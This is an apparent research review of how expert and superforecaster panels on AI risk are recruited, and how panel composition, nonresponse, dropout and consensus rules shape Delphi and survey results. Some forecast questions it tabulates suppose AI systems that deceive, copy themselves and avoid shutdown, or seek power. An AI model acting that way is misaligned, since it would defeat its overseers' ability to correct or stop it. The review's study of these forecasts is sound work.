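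Karger largely accepts the objection. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a "convenience sample" of people willing to do a four-month project, that some had ties to effective altruism, and that they were perhaps younger than most people's idea of an expert. He thinks there were reasons to ask these particular people, but he would have liked to sample from a defined list of perhaps 2,000. He does not claim that they represent experts in general, so the 3 per cent is best read as the median of 29 people who came forward.

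### LEAP and places for each profession

The institute's later panel, LEAP, comes closer to what Karger wanted. Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit the prominent experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They defined four professions, listed experts in each, and added superforecasters for comparison.

| Group | Main ways to qualify | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Being among the most-cited AI authors, with separate lists by age; writing a top-rated paper at NeurIPS or ICLR; being a leading AI professor at one of ten top-ranked universities | 76 |
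| Industry staff | Contributing to a leading lab's models; doing technical work at an AI company that has raised at least $500 million | 76 |
| Economists | Being highly cited on AI, technology or growth; belonging to the US Economic Experts Panel; attending a conference on the economics of AI | 68 |
| Policy researchers | Doing research at one of 62 think tanks or think-tank units, or at Epoch AI | 119 |
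| Superforecasters | Finishing a year of the government-sponsored forecasting tournament in the top 2 per cent, or building a very accurate record on a public forecasting site | 60 |

People on *TIME* magazine's lists of the hundred most influential people in AI could also join, under whichever profession suited them. The organisers classified members by their current job, so a computer scientist who had moved to an AI company counts as industry. Each of the four professions gets a quarter of the weight in the combined results, although policy researchers make up 35 per cent of the experts. The four professions made similar forecasts, but the organisers could only learn this by recruiting all four.

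"Policy experts" here mostly means people at think tanks. The organisers picked five research staff at random from each institution, and 75 of the 119 who joined work at 17 organisations, including Brookings, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. Ministers, legislators, regulators and their staff do not qualify this way. The organisers invited some employees of public bodies as economists, since the OECD, the US Census Bureau and the Bank for International Settlements were among the most common employers on the list of highly cited authors.

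An official at a safety regulator knows whether the agency could hire enough inspectors to enforce a new law, and a legislator's aide knows which clauses would be voted down, though a think-tank researcher may know more about AI than most officials do. For the official or the aide, the biggest uncertainty about AI regulation might be the size of a staffing budget or the position of a committee chair. To find cruxes like these, organisers would need to recruit from different lists, such as directories of regulators' technical staff or of legislative committee staff. They would probably also have to promise anonymity, because many officials cannot speculate in public.

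### Who replies

Non-response distorts an average only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. If a share r of those invited reply, the error in the average is:

(1 − r) × (average of those who replied − average of those who did not)

A low response rate can allow a large error in a survey's average, but it doesn't show that there is one. Suppose that 15 per cent of invitees reply and their average estimate of some risk is 10 per cent, while the others would have averaged 6 per cent. The survey's average is then too high by 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points. If both groups would have given the same average, the error is zero, however few reply.

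The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. According to AI Impacts, a more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4 per cent. For LEAP, the counts in Murphy and colleagues imply that about 11 per cent of the people on the policy lists took part, compared with 8.5 per cent each for economists and computer scientists and 3.5 per cent for industry. Another 59 experts joined in some other way. If most of them came by referral, about a third of the 172 recommended people took part, which would explain why organisers like referrals.

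AI Impacts took several steps to avoid attracting mainly people worried about AI. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The organisers sent at least four reminders and offered everyone $50, after finding in a trial that the payment substantially raised the response rate. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, and most of them probably left before the page that first mentioned extinction.

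Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as invitees in general. Most of these traits had no statistically significant link to forecasts, though women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

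Such a comparison cannot detect differences in opinion between people with the same job, sex and citation count. The figure for respondents who had thought little about the subject is more reassuring, because worry about AI is unlikely to be why they responded. But it supports the median more than the rest of the distribution. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject were more likely to give an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10 per cent, so if they were overrepresented, the survey would exaggerate how many researchers are very worried.

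LEAP's organisers also compared respondents with invitees. People with ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone working on AI safety, made up 14 per cent of invitees but 28 per cent of respondents. Staff of the top AI labs fell from 18 per cent of invitees to 8 per cent of respondents. When the organisers reweighted the answers to bring the panel closer to the invitees, the main results barely changed.

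If people with ties to effective altruism gave forecasts 20 points higher than everyone else's, increasing their share of the panel by 14 percentage points would raise its average forecast by only 2.8 points. But neither weighting nor resampling can recover a crux held only by lab employees who did not take part. They may also have stayed away for particular reasons, such as an employer who discourages outside forecasting.

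### Dropout and effort

Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out of the 2022 tournament. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the forecasts themselves, because those who stayed hardly changed theirs. This answer is incomplete because, if the people who left had started with different views, their departure would have skewed the final medians even if nobody had changed their mind. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute replaced the months of online discussion with a survey of 100 experts.

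Shorter surveys lose fewer people. In the AI Impacts survey, 95 per cent of respondents finished in 2023, up from 73 per cent in 2022. In repeated surveys, most dropouts seem to leave early. The number of LEAP experts completing a survey fell by 23 per cent after the first month and by 4 per cent after the second.

Participants also differ in how hard they work. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each LEAP survey and the median expert 44, although the experts' basic pay was twice as high, at about $167 a survey. Almost half of the superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'. If organisers draw candidate cruxes from these explanations, a superforecaster will probably supply more cruxes than an expert, regardless of who has better ideas.

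Some tournament participants complained that others barely engaged. Karger replied that the same could be said of any study, and that his got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of the same topics. He conceded that the quality of the discussion varied, and that some exchanges read like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He now thinks the organisers asked too many questions.

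### Country and language

About 60 per cent of the experts on LEAP's original lists live in North America, 23 per cent in Europe and 14 per cent in Asia. North Americans were also more likely to take part, and made up 67 per cent of respondents before weighting. The economists' lists lean further towards the United States because they include an American expert panel and conferences held there or online.

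The AI Impacts survey is more international. Among respondents who forecast human-level AI and whose place of study is known, 39 per cent took their first degree in Asia, 31 per cent in Europe and 26 per cent in North America. Those who had studied in Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the rest. This gap is almost as large as the 13-year shift in the survey's overall forecast between 2022 and 2023. People in Asia responded at 84 per cent of the general rate, so a higher response rate among them would probably have made the overall forecast earlier.

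AI Impacts drew its list from six venues that all publish in English, so it left out researchers who publish only in Chinese or Japanese. LEAP's organisers looked for contributors to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they could invite only people whose names and contact details they could find. A Chinese engineer whose employer does not publish names would have had little chance of joining either panel.

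## What Delphi research shows about panel selection

Leaving people out of a panel changes its results only if they would have answered differently. Researchers can test this directly by putting the same questions to differently composed panels and comparing the answers. They have done this, or something close to it, in business, energy and transport, but not often considering how heavily the Delphi method depends on its panelists.

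### Comparing panels on the same questions

*Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight* (Förster and von der Gracht, 2014) compared Delphi panelists from inside a company with panelists from outside it. A company planning its strategy can ask its own staff, who know the business, or outsiders, who may not share its assumptions. Förster and von der Gracht examined written arguments as well as ratings, and found several significant differences between the two panels' evaluations. They concluded that the choice of panelists should depend on the strategic purpose.

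A statistically significant difference can still be small, and comparing two panels involves many tests. The European air travel project described earlier had 17 statements, each rated for probability, impact and desirability. Comparing two panels on these ratings would take 51 tests, and two or three would probably show a significant difference by chance even if the panels thought alike.

For anyone looking for cruxes, the written arguments matter more than the ratings, because two panels can give the same rating for different reasons.

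The "outsiders" on a panel may also be people whom academics already know of. *Critical Issues Faced by Industries Associated with Food Science and Technology* describes a Delphi study with 27 internal experts, all from one university department, and 40 external experts from food companies and federal regulators. Academics nominated the external experts, so a food scientist unknown to academics had little chance of taking part.

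The clearest figures on how experts' professions affect their estimates come from nuclear power. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three studies in the United States and Europe that had asked experts what nuclear power would cost in 2030. Public-sector experts gave estimates 14 per cent higher than academics did, and industry experts 32 per cent higher. If academics put the cost at $5,000 per kilowatt of capacity, industry experts would put it at $6,600. Changing only the mix of a ten-person panel, from eight academics and two industry experts to two academics and eight industry experts, would then raise its average estimate from $5,320 to $6,280.

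These were not Delphi studies, and a cost is not a crux. But the researchers also estimated how much the experts expected public research spending to reduce costs. This is closer to a crux, because it concerns how much one fact would change a person's expectation of another. The estimated effect was 25 per cent stronger after they adjusted for differences between the experts, the technologies and the designs of the three studies, so simply pooling the answers would have made research spending look less useful than the experts thought it was. Panel composition was only one of these differences, so it may explain only part of the 25 per cent.

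### Values and interests

Researchers distinguish surface-level diversity, such as age and gender, from deep-level diversity, such as values and knowledge. In *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection*, Spickermann, Zimmermann and von der Gracht (2014) tested how both kinds affect panelists' tendency to choose the ends of a rating scale. Their Delphi was about the future of journeys that combine several means of transport. Panelists' values had a significant effect. Expertise mattered mostly in combination with other characteristics, and the effect of environmental values depended on age.

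This makes it harder to interpret differences between two professions' ratings. If the engineers on a panel rate a crux 5 out of 5 and the lawyers rate it 4, the engineers may consider it more important, or they may hold values associated with using the top of the scale. Standardising the scores corrects for some of this. The study measured how people use rating scales, but did not test whether people with different values propose different cruxes. They plausibly do, since someone who cares mainly about the environment has reason to consider questions that others ignore.

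Experts can also have a stake in the answer. A surgeon who judges when an operation is appropriate knows more about the operation than a general practitioner does, but also earns a living from performing it. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review, lists personal and institutional interests among the things that affect panelists' judgments, along with their professional knowledge, their values and what they believe most people in their field think. An AI company's employee and an AI safety researcher whose grant depends on public concern are in a position similar to the surgeon's. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who know the subject, so organisers usually mix experts who have a stake with others.

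*Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which summarises twelve reviews, reports that most of the panels examined were mixed, though patients took part in only 2 to 27 per cent of studies, depending on the review. A mixed panel doesn't show how its groups differ if the organisers pool everyone's ratings, because readers can't tell whether, for example, the patients agreed with the doctors. *The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes*, which deals with people who know a subject from living with it, reports that there are virtually no studies of how different expert groups judge. The few that exist suggest that judgements vary by group, but they provide little evidence for predicting how large the difference will be on a new topic such as AI.

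### What feedback does to a minority

Delphi panelists get feedback on the group's answers between rounds, so the choice of panelists can affect what each member says, whereas an unusual panelist in a one-off survey affects only the average.

Suppose sixteen of twenty panellists rate a proposed crux 2 out of 5 for importance and the other four rate it 5. The mean is 2.6. The organisers show everyone the result, and each person moves their rating 30 per cent of the way towards the mean. After two rounds, the majority rate the crux 2.3 and the minority rate it 3.8. The mean is still 2.6, but the gap between the groups has shrunk from 3 points to about 1.5.

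Suppose instead that the organisers had recruited four people of the first kind and sixteen of the second. The mean would have started and stayed at 4.4, and the gap would have shrunk just as much. Both panels would have reported growing agreement, but one would have agreed that the crux is fairly unimportant and the other that it is very important. Agreement within a panel is therefore poor evidence that a different panel would have reached the same conclusion.

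The mean can move as well, if the minority concedes more than the majority does. If the sixteen stay at 2 and the four move halfway towards 2 in each of two revisions, the mean falls from 2.6 to 2.15. Delphi researchers have also warned that people with minority views are more likely to drop out between rounds. If two of the four dropped out, the mean would fall from 2.6 to 2.33 without anyone changing their mind.

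Some of this movement is desirable. A panelist may have misread the question, or may learn from someone else's comment that the event they were worried about has already happened. The later rounds of the AI risk Delphi by Saeri and colleagues aimed partly to remove disagreements that came only from misunderstood definitions. Giving some weight to other people's views is often sensible for a forecast, but less clearly so for a crux. If the question is what would change *your* mind, learning that sixteen colleagues would not change theirs is at most a reason to check your reasoning.

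The form of the feedback also matters. If panelists see only an average, the four learn only that they are outnumbered, whereas their written reasons might persuade some of the sixteen. PH Gmünd's *delphi variants* describes the real-time Delphi, which has no separate rounds and shows participants the group's combined answers as soon as they have entered their own. What participants see therefore depends on who replied before them. If the economists reply in the first week and the engineers in the third, the engineers will be reacting to the economists' answers.

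### Consensus rules and policy Delphi

Many Delphi studies aim for consensus, and some drop the items that fail to reach it. Suppose organisers keep a crux only if at least 75 per cent of the panel rate it 4 or 5. A crux that only four of twenty panellists rate that highly is dropped, however good their reasons are. If every economist rates a crux 4 or 5 and nobody else does, it stays on the list only if economists make up at least three-quarters of the panel. Adding more economists without reaching that share doesn't save the crux.

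Which questions a study keeps also depends on what the panel has to agree about. Panelists can agree that a question is important while disagreeing about the answer, and someone looking for major uncertainties wants to find those questions. For example, nineteen of twenty panelists might consider it crucial whether AI agents will be able to work unsupervised, while the panel splits evenly on whether this will happen by 2035. A rule that requires agreement on importance would keep this question, but one that requires agreement on the probability would remove it.

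Organisers do not always set the rule for consensus in advance, or at least do not always report it. In the reviews that *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* summarises, 73.5 to 83.3 per cent of studies defined consensus in the published article. In the rest, readers cannot check whether the organisers chose a threshold after seeing which items it would remove.

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 as a way to explore opposing positions instead of reaching consensus. In a policy Delphi, the organizers would keep the four dissenters' crux, ask them for their reasons, show these to the other sixteen, and report both positions at the end. This method suits the search for cruxes much better, because a minority's question can reach the final report without winning a vote.

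Recruitment still limits which positions appear. *The art in policy Delphi practice* (Vicente Oliva, 2026) reviews 164 policy Delphi studies and points out that they do not rely on representative sampling. The number of people in each camp is therefore weak evidence of opinion outside the panel. Some of the studies had more than 1,000 participants, but they rarely explained how the organisers kept participants' judgments independent.

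A broad panel also creates practical problems. The questionnaire has to be long to cover everyone's concerns, and long questionnaires cause respondents to drop out in later rounds. People who are new to part of the subject may need a briefing, which can bias them. If the organisers of an AI study brief labour economists with a paper on AI takeover, for example, the economists will probably suggest more cruxes about takeover and fewer about wages.

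### The 2026 Delphi on AI risks

Saeri and colleagues, mainly at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran the largest recent Delphi on AI, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They recruited the experts in four ways: emailing people on a list compiled from conferences, publications and referrals; asking participants to nominate colleagues; publishing a form on which anyone could nominate themselves; and approaching people through professional networks. The first two methods produced 163 completed surveys from 826 invitations, a response rate of 20 per cent. The remaining experts, roughly 109 people or two in five of the panel, came through the open form or the networks.

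MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* required participants to have two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance, and most had both. These criteria leave out most people who study AI's abilities or economic effects without focusing on harm. The paper mentions risk managers at financial firms, staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, and government policymakers among the participants. But of the 227 people whose type of employer is known, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at leading AI companies. Of the 211 whose region is known, 167 were in North America or Europe and two in Africa.

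The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw histograms of the ratings, other people's anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. The form already contained their own earlier answers, so their ratings stayed the same unless they changed them. This probably reduced drift towards the majority. Participants could also read a minority's argument in the original comments even if the summary left it out. In all, 214 people (79 per cent) completed all three rounds.

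The comments show experts reacting to one another, both by revising their ratings and by disagreeing with the majority. One expert raised their rating of how responsible governments are for AI that works worse for some groups of people. Another rejected the majority view that developers are mainly responsible for security flaws, and blamed the organisations that deploy the models. A third compared AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers for discrimination.

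Experts rated the severity of only the risks in which they claimed expertise. For a separate question, all 272 saw the whole list and chose up to three that concerned them most. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. "Catastrophe" means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030, if companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks.

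| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Whole panel naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competition leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | Not in top five |
| People use AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
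| AI concentrates power and wealth | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| AI spreads false information by accident | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | Not in top five |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risks overlap, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining these figures into one overall probability.

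The order of the top five risks depends heavily on who answered. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. If about four of the 71 specialists in false information had rated that risk one point higher, its score would have matched the top scores. The study therefore supports the claim that the experts considered these five risks among the most severe, but it doesn't support ranking the five against each other.

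A different group rated each risk, but the groups overlapped heavily because the average participant claimed expertise in about eight of the 24. The smallest group, with 34 people, rated environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own areas. This would distort the ranking only if some groups were more biased than others, for example if people who study environmental harm were more biased towards their subject than people who study transparency.

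Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the whole panel chose its top concerns but twentieth when specialists rated severity. Non-specialists may worry about it more than specialists do. People may also have taken "most concerned" to include how likely or how close a harm is, as well as how bad. Because both the raters and the question changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

Participants do not seem to have simply chosen their own specialities as top concerns. The most common areas of expertise were transparency, claimed by 60 per cent of participants, and governance failure, claimed by 57 per cent. Neither was among the five most common top concerns.

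Saeri and colleagues report results for the panel as a whole and do not compare academics with company staff, or Europeans with Asians. They have published the data, so others could make these comparisons, but some would be very weak because they would rely on so few people. For example, the nine panelists from leading AI companies were unusually well placed to judge the risk from competition between developers. If they claimed expertise at the same rate as everyone else, only about two of them rated it.

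Small groups also had little influence on whether ratings counted as consensus. For ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, consensus required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. Suppose that government staff all rate an actor's responsibility as 5 and everyone else rates it as 3. The result would still count as consensus if government staff were no more than 10 per cent of the raters, and the headline result would not show their disagreement. They made up about 5 per cent of this panel. However, items that failed the test stayed in the study, and the researchers set no consensus threshold for severity.

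The rule also makes agreement easier to find at the top of the scale than in the middle. Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met the rule, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A median of 5 on a five-point scale requires at least half the raters to choose 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur when hardly anyone chooses 3. Experts may well also agree more about extreme cases.

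### A fixed list of 24 risks

The panel could rank the 24 risks in any order but could not add to them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) supplied the list by collecting existing classifications of AI risks and sorting their contents into categories. In effect, those earlier classifications determined which risks the panel considered. Another 272 experts from entirely different fields could have produced a completely different ranking, but they would have ranked the same 24 risks.

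Participants could object in the comments. One asked for another category of people affected by AI, for those refused a loan or a job because someone else uses a biased system. The category "affected stakeholders" arguably covered them already. But if it had not, the comment would not have changed the list, because the later rounds asked people to rate the same categories again.

A fixed list also determines how finely the panel can distinguish between risks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot. An expert who fears the first and dismisses the second has to give one rating for both. If the organisers had split the category, one half might have ranked first and the other near the bottom.

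The list included the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale covered harm only to people, property, institutions and the environment. Experts found the item hard to rate. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and warned against taking its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. Changing the panel would not have fixed this, because the problem was in the scale.

A fixed list ensures that everyone rates the same items, lets the organisers compare results over time, and keeps a risk from being left out just because no participant thought of it. Drawing on dozens of earlier classifications probably also gave the study a wider range of risks than a few interviews would have.

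### From risk ratings to cruxes

The study's findings on recruitment, specialists and consensus rules are relevant to any panel that ranks cruxes, although the study itself ranked harms.

One part of the study comes closer to identifying cruxes. Experts estimated each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The gap between the two answers shows how much an expert's estimate depends on those efforts. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent. For competition between developers, it fell from 16.6 to 7 per cent.

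These figures allow a rough calculation of the value of information. Suppose an expert's answers match the averages and the expert sees a 50 per cent chance that the efforts will happen. Before finding out, this expert puts the chance of catastrophe halfway between the two figures, at about 17 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12 per cent for competition. The earlier formulas give a value for finding out of about 1.8 per cent of the maximum for dangerous capabilities and 3.1 per cent for competition. Whether the efforts happen is therefore a stronger crux for competition, even though dangerous capabilities had the higher chance of catastrophe in both scenarios.

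The real values could be quite different. Averages hide the differences between experts who think mitigation changes everything and those who think it changes nothing. The experts may also have imagined different policies, since the description was deliberately brief. The two scenarios had no probabilities attached. Asking each expert how likely the mitigations are would have let the researchers calculate a value for each expert and compare the values across professions.

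## Cruxes ranked by superforecasters and by AI-risk experts

Researchers need a person's own probabilities to work out how much a crux is worth to that person. The Forecasting Research Institute collected them in two studies that compared superforecasters who consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely with AI-risk experts who consider it fairly likely. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the two sides spent eight weeks looking for cruxes together. In the conditional trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, experts proposed cruxes in separate interviews, and both groups then rated a selection of them.

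The eight superforecasters who rated questions for the conditional trees study also took part in the adversarial collaboration, and the study's eleven expert raters came from the collaboration's list of candidates. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned experts

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues set one up because superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after the 2022 tournament, and some critics suspected that the participants had not properly engaged with each other's arguments.

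The researchers deliberately recruited people who disagreed. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject specialists. In the tournament, they had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent, and they had stood out for their reasoning. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people likely to put it above 10 per cent. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of the people they found also had good forecasting records. Because the researchers selected for disagreement, the gap between the camps doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

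The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

The skeptics first read a series of essays on AI risk. Participants then argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other camp, in which each summarised the other's view and suggested cruxes. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes, then wrote four detailed questions that took about an hour each.

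By the end, the median skeptic's forecast had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, which was happening anyway after the release of GPT-4.

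Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between the two camps. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the camps' accounts mostly matched. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned camp's list began with the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the skeptics' version of that list left it out. The skeptics started from the view that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. These starting points can lead to very different probabilities. If extinction requires five independent events, each with a 50 per cent chance, its probability is about 3 per cent, but if survival requires five such events, the probability of extinction is about 97 per cent.

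### The camps' strongest cruxes

The table shows the median percent of maximum VOI in each camp for some of the highest-ranked questions due to resolve by 2030.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
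| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |

For both the concerned participants and the skeptics, the top crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would also learn something if superforecasters became more worried, but the median skeptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers became less worried. One skeptic said that these researchers seemed to think very differently and had not been convincing so far, so the skeptic saw little reason to follow them if they later changed their minds.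 Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants mostly expected their peers to move only if surprising new information came out. If so, a planner learns little from such a crux, because it doesn't specify what that information would be.

The skeptics' next choice fits their argument that killing everyone is very hard, since they would have to reconsider if the technology to do it were on its way. The concerned camp cared more about alignment. Both camps gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5 per cent chance by 2030, but such a solution would lower the median concerned participant's forecast on the ultimate question to 2 per cent and leave the median skeptic's at 0.1 per cent.

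Rosenberg and colleagues report that the camps' top five cruxes did not overlap, apart from the general theme of peers changing their minds. That result depends on their choice to rank the questions by raw value of information (VOI), which put the question on dangerous capabilities eighth among those the skeptics answered for 2030. Ranked by percent of maximum VOI, the question is in both top fives, second for the skeptics and fifth for the concerned camp. The time participants spent on it may also have mattered. The skeptics' median for this question was 0.05 per cent in the ten-minute version, which was worded slightly differently, and 0.90 per cent in the hour-long one.

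Some popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median member of either camp. These included whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4 per cent a year until 2030, and whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release. Many participants thought that 4 per cent growth could easily happen without AI, or saw little connection between growth and catastrophe. Growth could still be a leading crux for a labour economist whose ultimate question was about wages.

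Much faster growth did matter to the concerned camp. The researchers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2070. The question was worth 8.93 per cent of the maximum to the median concerned participant, more than any question due by 2030, but only 0.02 per cent to the median skeptic. Such growth would make ten of the 22 participants more worried and eight less worried, while four would not change their forecasts. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close.

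### The shared crux on dangerous capabilities

The researchers also looked for questions that would bring the camps closer together. Pairing each of the eleven skeptics with each of the eleven concerned participants gave 121 pairs. For 49 of these pairs, one of the two versions of the dangerous capabilities question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

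The pair with the median result were a skeptic and a concerned participant to whom the researchers gave the names Blake and Yael.

| | Now | If evaluators find the capabilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's forecast of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15 per cent chance that evaluators would find these capabilities by the end of 2030, and Yael gave 31.5 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 22 per cent. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues instead measured disagreement by divergence, which falls by 5.35 per cent, and reduced the original gap by that percentage to get 21.48 points. By either calculation, this crux, one of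 the best that 22 people found in eight weeks, would narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

Blake and Yael would agree more if evaluators did not find the capabilities, because Yael would worry less, and would disagree more if evaluators did find them. The median skeptic would react to such a finding more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but gave it only a 1 per cent chance. Some of the concerned participants thought it would mean the danger was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it in time.

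The 5 per cent is small partly because the skeptics' forecasts were so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of raising it to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. The researchers also asked about each crux separately, so several surprising answers together might close more of the gap than the individual results suggest.

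The camps disagreed much more about what would happen after 2030. Both expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100; the skeptics' median probability was 90 per cent and the concerned camp's was 88. But the concerned camp's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When the researchers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median probabilities were 40 per cent for the concerned camp and 30 for the skeptics. If that had been the ultimate question, the researchers would have had trouble dividing these 22 people into two camps, and the cruxes might have been more similar too.

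### Where the conditional trees questions came from

McCaslin and colleagues used snowball sampling to find 21 experts to interview, starting with recommendations from their funders and their own networks. They hoped for a range of opinion, but 13 of the experts put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 above 10 per cent and only one put it below 1 per cent. To compensate, the researchers chose three superforecasters with lower estimates. The interviewers still usually asked for signs that the risk was rising, so interviewees had less opportunity to suggest reassuring events. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

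Fifteen of the 21 experts named indicators of alignment among the best warning signs. Some thought there might be convincing evidence of a powerful system with the wrong goals, and others worried that alignment research would fail or that developers would ignore safety. Ten experts and all three superforecasters named concrete harms, such as AI systems causing deaths or large financial losses.

The researchers compared the topics of the resulting 75 questions with those of 265 AI questions from public forecasting platforms. A question could belong to more than one topic.

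| Topic | Questions from interviews | Questions from platforms |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 59% | 72% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 39% | 49% |
| Alignment | 33% | 18% |
| Harm caused by AI | 33% | 10% |

Alignment was nearly twice as common among the interview questions, and harm was more than three times as common. One would expect roughly this result from interviewing people who work on AI risk and asking them about extinction. If the researchers had interviewed 21 economists instead, the second row would probably have been very different.

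The superforecasters also judged the interview questions more informative than popular platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average, a statistically significant difference. Among later questions, they scored eleven times as high, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.10).

However, the comparison favours the interviews, because most of the interview questions had already been filtered for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. To check the filter, McCaslin and colleagues had included two interview questions drawn at random from those that had scored poorly. The superforecasters gave these 0.26 and 0.02 per cent of the maximum, no better than the leading platform questions, which scored 0.28 and 0.27 per cent. So part of the interview questions'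 ninefold advantage probably comes from the filtering.

### Two rankings of thirteen questions

The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.25 per cent, and the experts' was 16.8 per cent. Both groups rated thirteen questions, eleven from the interviews and two from the platforms. Each expert answered only some of the questions, so four to six experts rated each one, compared with seven or eight superforecasters. The scores are mean percentages of the maximum value of information (VOI).

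| Question | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or movement ("administrative disempowerment") | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
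| A costly incident reveals a deceptive AI | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned ("no aligned AGI") | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes for human in long text interviews | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI does top executives' jobs, or research productivity passes its 1930 level | 2050 | 0.26% | 1.12% |
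| Charitable giving collapses, or corruption or autocracy rises sharply | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |
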